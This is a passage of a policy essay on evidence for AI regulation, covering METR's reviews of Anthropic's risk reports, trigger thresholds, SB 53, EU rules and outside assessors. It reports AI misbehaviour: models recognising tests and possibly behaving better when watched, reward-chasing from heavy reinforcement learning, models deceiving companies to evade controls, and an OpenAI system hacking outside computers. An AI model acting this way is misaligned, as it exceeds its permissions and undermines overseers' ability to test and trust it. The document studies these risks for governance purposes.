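An assessor can agree with a company that a risk is low and still reject the company's evidence. METR did this in October 2026, after Anthropic rated the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's wishes as "low", up from "very low".

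One of the claims in Anthropic's report is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive and undiscovered tendency to cause harm. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic considers that each argument on its own makes such a tendency "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The overall conclusion of "very unlikely" is stronger, which is reasonable only if the four arguments are not all likely to be wrong for the same reason. For example, if the models could recognise tests, this might undermine both the tests of the current models and the good record of the earlier ones.

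In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

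In terms of the earlier arithmetic, METR's low estimate came more from *p* than from the tests. Suppose an assessor sets *p* at 5% because the model seems too weak to do much damage, and thinks the company's tests would detect a problem only 20% of the time. A negative result then lowers the estimate only to 4%. The assessor can honestly call the risk low, but would have said almost the same without the tests.

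Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR says it did not change its conclusions. METR saw examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell, so someone who read only the public report would probably have been too reassured.

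METR reached similar verdicts on a different danger, that models will speed up research so much that people cannot keep up with the consequences. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

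"METR agrees that the risk is low" is an accurate account of these reviews, but it would mislead a minister deciding whether to relax the rules for next year's models, because it omits the reason the risk is low. If the current model is too weak to do much harm, a more capable successor needs a new assessment. If safeguards would stop the harm, the minister should ask who has tried to break them.

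## Writing thresholds that trigger action

A government that has decided how much evidence would justify a measure still has to say when the measure applies. It can do this with a trigger, such as a specific score on a test. Without a trigger, officials and companies would have to argue the whole case again for every new model.

### What makes a good trigger

Nobody can measure danger directly, so lawmakers tie duties to something measurable that tends to rise with it. In the California report of 2025, Bommasani and colleagues give computing cost and number of users as examples and call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise policymakers to be clear about a rule's purpose before choosing its measure. Whether a law against AI-assisted bioweapons applies to a model should depend on what the model can do, however few people use it. A law on chatbots that give bad medical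 advice might sensibly use the number of users, because a cheap model with 100 million users can hurt more people than an expensive one with a thousand.

The measurement must also be available in time to act on it. A company can test a finished model before releasing it, but a limit on what companies may train must use a figure they know before training ends.

Companies may also adjust whatever the rule measures. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define which uses of computing power count as improving AI, so that companies could limit them. They wanted a definition that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work, and that experts would mostly apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would be hardest to evade, but a company would then gain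 nothing by moving computing power into safety research. They chose a more complicated definition, even though it would count some harmless work, because they thought that was better than missing work that speeds up AI.

Policymakers also need a way to revise triggers when a technology changes fast. Bommasani and colleagues want them to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its numerical value, and recent experience with training compute shows why.

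### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, which the state passed a year after the SB 1047 veto, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Performing that many would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second.

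In 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using training compute as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to book and pay for the chips, and outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. But Heim and Koessler advised against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to closer examination, and the results should determine what happens next.

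A filter like this can catch many harmless models, since each one only has to take a test, but it must not miss dangerous ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the Californian line might miss many capable models. Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the line, since the statement covers only "most" of them. But backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, so the company did not get under the line by leaving them out.

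A lower threshold would help for a while. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about two years, and lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again.

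Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. The developer would still need enormous compute, but would use much of it to run experiments and generate training data. A law can count the compute used to generate the data, but it can hardly account for everything the engineers learned from earlier experiments.

A badly chosen threshold is easier to correct for under the EU's law than under California's. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold itself, whereas California's legislature would have to pass another law to do so.

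### Capability levels

A trigger can instead depend on what tests show a model can do. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to name levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Several have since published safety frameworks that set such levels.

Under its framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the next level, "Critical", needs safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind's framework, which reached its third version in September 2025, has similar levels and adds a lower *alert threshold*, meant to leave time to prepare. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for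 help with cyberattacks but not the level itself, and the company began preparing in case a later version reached that level.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference in China, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no compute figure. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they want capability thresholds set before anyone deploys a system, along with ways to roll it back or shut it down.

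Capability levels are more closely tied to the danger than compute is, and they apply equally to cheap and expensive models. But the developer learns the test result only after paying for much of the training, and the test may miss abilities the model has. The wording of a threshold can also be vague. If a larger trial confirmed the 14-point gap in cell culture that the Active Site trial found between novices with and without AI, OpenAI's definition alone wouldn't determine whether that gap counted as "meaningful" help, and a company could decide either way.

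### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. The result is called a base model, and its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Later, in *reinforcement learning*, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this figure over all *tokens*, the words or parts of words that the model handles as single units. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 40% the loss would be 0.92.

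In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using limits based partly on loss to slow AI development when necessary. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) includes the losses of OpenAI's base models, figures that companies normally keep secret. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Loss could therefore give warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

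That range may be close. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new pace, compared with about 17 months at the old one. Developers who had agreed on a limit in 2025 might have expected far more time to reach 0.70 than they would get. The trend comes from only 13 models and a small amount of test text. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape may be an artefact of the measurement.

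Kaplan wrote his article in reply to this proposal. He praised OpenAI for publishing the data and released Anthropic's own losses, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 give the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

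| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, and that much of the 22-point gap between them came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart but differed little in loss. A model with a low loss is therefore probably quite capable, but one with a high loss may be capable too.

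Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be easy to evade. A developer could change the last steps of pretraining so that the base model predicted text slightly worse, without affecting the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost almost nothing. But making a model look weaker on a broad capability index would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game.

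Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company divides the page into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, the first reports a loss of 0.90 per token and the second reports 0.69, which appears to reach Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim raised this objection because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI staff answered that the adjustment is easy. They are right if everyone uses the same test text, because the companies could then divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

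Kaplan's most important objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. Heavy reinforcement learning can turn a mistake in what developers reward into a habit of chasing high scores by any means. Anthropic gave four Claude models the same later training and found that the rating for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan admits this is weak evidence, because the largest model also recognised tests most often and may have behaved better for that reason. More pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

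The o3 example shows that a limit based only on loss is inadequate, but Pachocki did not propose one, since he also wrote of "other measurements." The two companies' main disagreement is over how much to rely on loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These measurements could reveal a danger inside a company before it releases anything.

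A limit on models also leaves companies free to continue their research. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warned that companies would keep finding better training methods while they waited, so the first model after the limit was lifted might be much more capable. He would rather limit companies' total compute or delay their use of new models.

### Incidents and observed harm

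An obligation can also begin when something goes wrong. A law might let a regulator suspend a model after it has broken into three outside systems in a year. Nobody then has to argue about whether a test resembles real life, but the evidence can come much too late, as it did for the 737 MAX.

Near misses can trigger action before a disaster happens, but only if companies report them. Suppose a type of disaster usually follows about 30 near misses. If each near miss independently has a one in ten chance of being reported, there is a 4% chance that the regulator hears of none before the disaster. If each has a one in 50 chance, that figure is 55%. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

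Incident triggers work well for frequent harms that people can recover from, such as fraud, because the regulator soon has enough cases to see a pattern. They work poorly for biological attacks, because attackers would hide their preparations and the first reported case might already be a catastrophe.

### If-then commitments

A company or government can commit to a response before anyone reaches the threshold that triggers it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise these *if-then commitments* in 2024, gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. If a company found that its model could do this, it would have to ensure that users could not easily get such help.

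The idea appeals to people who disagree about timing. Someone who expects the ability within six months gets a firm plan, and someone who expects it in 20 years gives up almost nothing by agreeing. They still have to agree on the test and on what happens afterwards, and most commitments have been weak on these details.

Vague conditions are a long-standing problem. DuPont never specified what evidence would count when it made its promise about CFCs. Pachocki's proposal still has a similar gap because it calls for a concrete milestone but leaves the industry to choose it. Companies that have already reached a limit will be tempted to choose an easy milestone.

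Companies have also changed commitments as they came due. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round a few days late, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model by sophisticated insiders.

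Some changes of this kind are sensible, because a company learns which of its rules work. The timing in May 2025 was worse than the change itself. A company that revises a standard just before having to meet it can't easily show that it would have made the same change otherwise. One remedy is to apply a weaker standard only to models whose training begins after the company announces the change.

Even when a condition is clear, somebody has to decide whether a model has met it, and usually that is the company. Outside assessors help, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows their limits. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern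 is real, but the redactions prevent the public from checking the reasoning. A government office with the right to see everything could check it without publishing the redacted evidence.

The hardest problem is competitors who made no promise. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, though OpenAI says it would announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not put the required safeguards in place, arguing that stopping while others continued would not make people safer. It can still choose to slow down, and Faisal reports that in late November the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. But the public can't rely on such choices as it can on a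 promise, and companies are unlikely to keep promises that hold them back for long unless a law or an agreement binds their rivals too.

### An example of a complete trigger

Suppose a legislature wants to stop companies from giving the public access to AI models that help novices grow dangerous viruses. It could write the following trigger. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the trigger | Rule |
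|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or as capable as such a model on a general index |
| Measurement | A secret written test of virology problem-solving, marked out of 100 |
| Danger line | 70 |
| Trigger for safeguards | 54 |
| Who decides | A government testing institute |
| Deadline | Tests before release and every three months afterwards, with one month to report the result and act on it |
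| Action at 54 | Safeguards that outside experts have failed to break, and no publication of the weights |
| Action at 70 | Sale only to screened laboratories |
| If the result is inconclusive | The safeguards required at 54 apply for 90 days |

The legislature has decided that a model on general sale should not raise novices' success rate at a harmless laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points compared with using the internet alone. Laboratory trials take too long to run on every model, so the institute relies on the written test. Trials of older models suggest that a score of about 70 on that test corresponds to the 10-point rise.

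If the safeguards began at 70, they would often come too late. When the institute compared test scores with laboratory results, the test understated a model's ability by more than 8 points about one time in 20. Scores also rise by about 2 points a month as developers update their models and users find better ways to prompt them. Up to three months may pass before the next test, and reporting and acting take another month, so a model could gain 8 points before anything happened. If *D* is the danger line, *m* the margin for error, *r* the monthly progress, *t* the months between tests and *a* the months needed to report and act, the trigger should be

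*D* − *m* − *r*(*t* + *a*) = 70 − 8 − 2 × (3 + 1) = 54.

If progress doubled to 4 points a month, the trigger would have to fall to 46, though the institute could keep it at 54 by testing every month. If progress became seven times faster, as the fall in OpenAI's loss did in 2026, the trigger would drop to 6 without more frequent testing and apply to almost every model. Continuous testing would raise it only to 48, because a model would gain 14 points during the month allowed for reporting and acting. Capability scores have not accelerated as much as the fall in loss, but a regulator that expects fast progress should shorten its response time as well as test more often.

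The rule also has to make cheating difficult. The institute tests a version of the model without safeguards, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for inability. It keeps the questions secret and replaces some of them each time. The general capability index covers models that stay below the compute threshold, as many Claude models would have under California's figure.

The institute's result takes effect automatically, because a minister who had to approve each restriction would face pressure from the company just when the restriction was needed. The company can appeal to a court, but the safeguards stay in place until the court decides.

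The law also has to define an inconclusive result in advance. Here, a result is inconclusive if two runs differ by more than 8 points, if the model appears to have recognised the test, or if the developer has not given the institute full access. The safeguards then apply for 90 days while the institute investigates. The institute can extend them once, for another 90 days, if it publishes its reasons. This limit prevents it from using weak tests to justify safeguards indefinitely. If the result is inconclusive because the developer withheld access, the safeguards last until the developer cooperates, so it gains nothing by making its model hard to test.

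### Moving the trigger

A lower trigger misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more safe ones. Suppose the institute expects to test 200 models, 20 of which are already dangerous or will become dangerous before anyone can act on their next test. It uses past results to estimate what would happen at four possible triggers.

| Trigger for safeguards | False alarms among 180 safe models | Missed dangers among 20 dangerous models |
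|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 | 10 |
| 62 | 16 | 4 |
| 54 | 36 | 1 |
| 46 | 72 | 0 |

Lowering the trigger from 70 to 62 catches six more dangerous models and adds 12 false alarms, or two for each additional model caught. Lowering it from 62 to 54 adds almost seven false alarms for each additional dangerous model caught, and lowering it from 54 to 46 adds 36.

Under the expected-loss rule, whether to lower the threshold another step depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost $20 million per model, and a missed dangerous model has a one in 2,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $500 million. Moving from 62 to 54 is worthwhile because it costs about $133 million in false alarms for each additional dangerous model caught. Moving from 54 to 46 would cost $720 million for each one, so the legislature should stop at 54. If it thought the chance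 of catastrophe was one in 1,000, the expected loss would be $1 billion and 46 would be the better choice.

A more expensive action should have a higher threshold. Restricting a model to screened laboratories might cost $300 million in lost sales and benefits. Starting that restriction at 62 instead of 70 would cost $3.6 billion in extra false alarms but avoid only $3 billion in expected losses. The legislature should therefore require safeguards at 54 but wait until 70 to restrict a model to screened laboratories.

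## Making rules that produce evidence

A trigger works only if someone takes the measurement and reports it. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, and they often benefit from not collecting it or from keeping it private. A rule can require them to look for dangers, write down what they find and show it to someone who can check it.

### Why companies produce too little evidence

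Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw that would cost $50 million to fix. If nobody finds the flaw, it will do $200 million of harm, of which the company will lose $20 million in damages and lost sales. On average, testing and fixing costs the company $6 million and saves it $2 million, so the company is better off not testing. Society as a whole would gain $14 million on average from the test.

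Companies have another reason not to look for dangers, because written records of what they find can be used against them in court. Ford's own crash tests of its Pinto showed that the fuel tank could leak when the car was hit from behind. Lawyers for Richard Grimshaw, who suffered severe burns in a Pinto as a boy, used the tests against Ford, and a California appeal court upheld the damages he had won in 1981. Casper and colleagues cite this case to explain why companies avoid documenting dangers. They argue that if the law made every AI developer keep such records and let outsiders examine them, developers would compete to look careful. AI laws of this kind are too new to have tested that prediction.

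Companies publish a good deal voluntarily, but they choose the wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. The public wording was defensible, but an official who had to act at a factor of two would have needed the estimate and caveats in the private version.

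### Fifteen measures and what they are for

Casper and colleagues' 15 objectives for governments fall into five groups. The table compares them with the revised position that the 17 academics and three others published in July 2025, and with SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

| Purpose | Casper and colleagues' objectives | The academics' position in 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which models exist | Register of models; basic facts and intended behaviour; computing power used | Disclosure by major companies | Basic facts on release, no register |
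| Finding dangers | Risk assessments by the developer; risk assessments by outsiders | Encourage testing before release, with trusted outsiders | Large developers publish summaries of their assessments, but need not hire outsiders |
| Explaining precautions | Plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures | Publish safety frameworks and test results | Large developers publish a safety framework |
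| Learning what happens in use | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-made content | Monitoring after release and databases of harm | Incident reports |
| Letting others check | Government AI institutes; access to documents; comparison of documents in court; protection for whistleblowers | Public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers | Protection for some whistleblowers |

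Comparing documents in court is the least familiar idea. If someone sued a developer over a harmful model, the judge could compare the developer's safety records with those of its competitors. A company that had skipped a test all its rivals ran would have to explain why. Standards could then rise without a regulator writing them, but the comparison would not help if every company had skipped the test.

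When Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none let courts do this. The EU fully met nine of the 15 objectives and partly met five. Britain met only one, by having a government AI institute. The United States also had one, and a proposed rule would have partly covered registration and computing power.

The academics put more weight on the public, because journalists, campaigners and university researchers often discover harms first. They also wanted developers and outside testers to publish the conditions of each test, including how long the testers had, whether the developer paid them and whether they could publish bad results. Without those details, a reader can't estimate how likely the test was to find a problem. They noted that nobody had yet settled who must report harm after release, what counts as harm and who should be told.

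### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended in the California report. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the state checks them.

The law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It counts a developer as "large" if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

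| What the company must supply | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All covered | The public | On release |
| A safety framework | Large | The public | Reviewed yearly, with changes published within 30 days |
| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, and the part outsiders played | Large | The public | On release |
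| Summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | All covered | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All covered | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

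Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

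The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do in response, and how it protects the weights. Each company sets its own danger level, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law's best feature is that it makes these voluntary promises enforceable. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less, so officials should watch for frameworks that become vaguer at each yearly review.

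California has few ways to verify what companies report. The attorney general can sue a company for a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law gives no agency the power to test models and requires no audits. The state therefore depends on insiders to say when a published account is wrong. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger might not qualify. Other California laws protect workers who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous model may not break any law.

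### The first year of SB 53

In 2026 an OpenAI system hacked into outside computers, an early test of the law's definition of an incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the case. Scott Wiener, the law's author, called that a mistake. A model that breaks into another organisation's computers but injures nobody may not fit any of the law's categories, even though this is the kind of near miss a regulator could learn most from before anyone is hurt.

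Another late change makes the gap slow to close. Earlier drafts let the attorney general write rules on the law's main definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the final version instead has the state's Department of Technology advise the legislature on changing those definitions. Lawmakers therefore have to pass a new law to redefine an incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, reviews how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because the law produces information for later rules without fixing those rules now. It notes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models that exploit unknown software flaws and get into external databases. Its recommendations include stronger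 outside testing, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies choices the state has to make early, such as how much detail to expect in a framework and which incident reports to examine first.

This is a friendly assessment. Its writers include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report that proposed the approach and now works at Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. The assessment discloses these ties. Its central claim, that SB 53 lets the government verify what companies say, is still closer to the law's aim than to what the law does now.

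California has begun to go further, prompted more by incidents than by the first year of reports. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that after the hacks the governor ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024. In November the state announced its next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

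### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

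Differences in reporting deadlines affect how quickly officials learn of a problem. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. A short deadline is useful if officials can act on an incomplete report. Otherwise, it may produce a hasty account that the company has to correct later.

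The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request corrective measures. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Most leading developers follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due within five days, so a break-in that SB 53 does not cover could fall under the European code.

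Companies still make many of the choices behind the documents, so access does not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI counted refusals of dangerous tasks as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70 by OpenAI's method and 40 if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and the company disclosed it, but a regulator comparing two companies needs to know whether both made the same choice.

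Martino Lena proposes that the Commission's AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgments. Each developer would state what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then see which companies had made unusual decisions without having to set a standard it might soon regret. The list would need regular updates, and companies could respond with stock phrases, but it would cost little compared with the tests themselves.

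### Outside assessors and redacted evidence

An outside assessor can check evidence that a company won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of training. The company has therefore begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also wants assessors to be independent and to hold no shares in the company they assess. But independence is a matter of degree. Accenture, another of its evaluators, is a consultancy that partners with Anthropic to help its own clients use Anthropic's models.

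METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, was an unusually thorough attempt to gather evidence from inside an AI company. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

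Readers can check some of this against the public figures, which put the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and at 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. These figures are stronger evidence that progress has sped up than that its pace has doubled. They don't show whether the gains extend to messier work without clear answers.

Readers can't check the redacted evidence, which METR relied on most. It includes the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and any forecast for the next year depends on that analysis. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment in weighing the evidence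 as well as its accuracy in reporting it.

How much an assessor's endorsement should count depends on how strict the assessor is. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's claim of low risk is true. If a strict assessor endorses 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its endorsement should raise the reader's estimate to about 95%. If a lenient assessor endorses 95% of true claims and 70% of false ones, its endorsement should raise the estimate only to about 84%. When the evidence is secret, the public can't easily tell which kind of assessor the company has hired. Cotra argues for publishing evidence on the same grounds, because it lets other scientists judge the evaluators.

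An assessor also deserves more trust when its finding hurts the company that gave it access. That adds only a little trust here, because the finding supported a warning Anthropic's chief executive had already given in September, that AI was increasingly building its successors. The finding might also impress investors.

METR limited the damage from confidentiality by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions rest on hidden material. Other assessors should do the same. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A legislature could do that without passing a law, though it would need experts to interpret the report. Another option is to publish sensitive figures later, since a figure that would help a rival today may be of little use in 18 months. Releasing it then would show whether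 the assessor had judged it well.

Assessors can also produce evidence that a company hasn't gathered. Cotra argues that this matters more now than verifying companies' claims, which are usually too vague to prove or disprove. For example, an assessor can confirm that a company followed its plan for monitoring AI agents, but someone still has to find out whether the plan would catch a misbehaving agent. A law that requires audits should therefore let the assessor choose some of the questions.

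### Protecting outside researchers

Outside researchers can test any model the public can use, but testing a safeguard means trying to defeat it, which most companies' terms of service forbid. Researchers who do so risk losing their accounts or being sued. In May 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise that researchers who follow stated rules won't face such penalties. Similar protections already exist in American cybersecurity.

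The 20 academics wanted governments to put this protection into law. Casper and colleagues asked only for a requirement that developers document any safe harbour they offer. Legal protection is better because a company could withdraw its own promise after an embarrassing finding. SB 53 includes neither the legal protection nor the documentation requirement.

People who want to misuse a model could pretend to be researchers, so the protection needs conditions. A law could require researchers to register a study in advance, report serious flaws to the company first and wait, say, 90 days before publishing. It could also restrict the most dangerous biological tests to approved laboratories. Under these conditions, most research on bias, fraud and weak safeguards could still go ahead at almost no public cost.

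### Objections to reporting rules

Opponents worry about the cost to small companies. SB 53 addresses most of this concern by requiring little from small developers above its compute threshold beyond basic facts and incident reports. But whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue last year, so a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product to sell would count as small and would not have to publish a framework. Lawmakers could fix this by counting spending on AI development as well as revenue.

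A second worry is that companies will produce uninformative paperwork. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded that the cited results gave little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. A regulator that checked only whether the company had filed a report would have accepted this one. The remedy is to pay people to read the reports and let them demand better evidence, since paying for this review costs far less than producing the reports.

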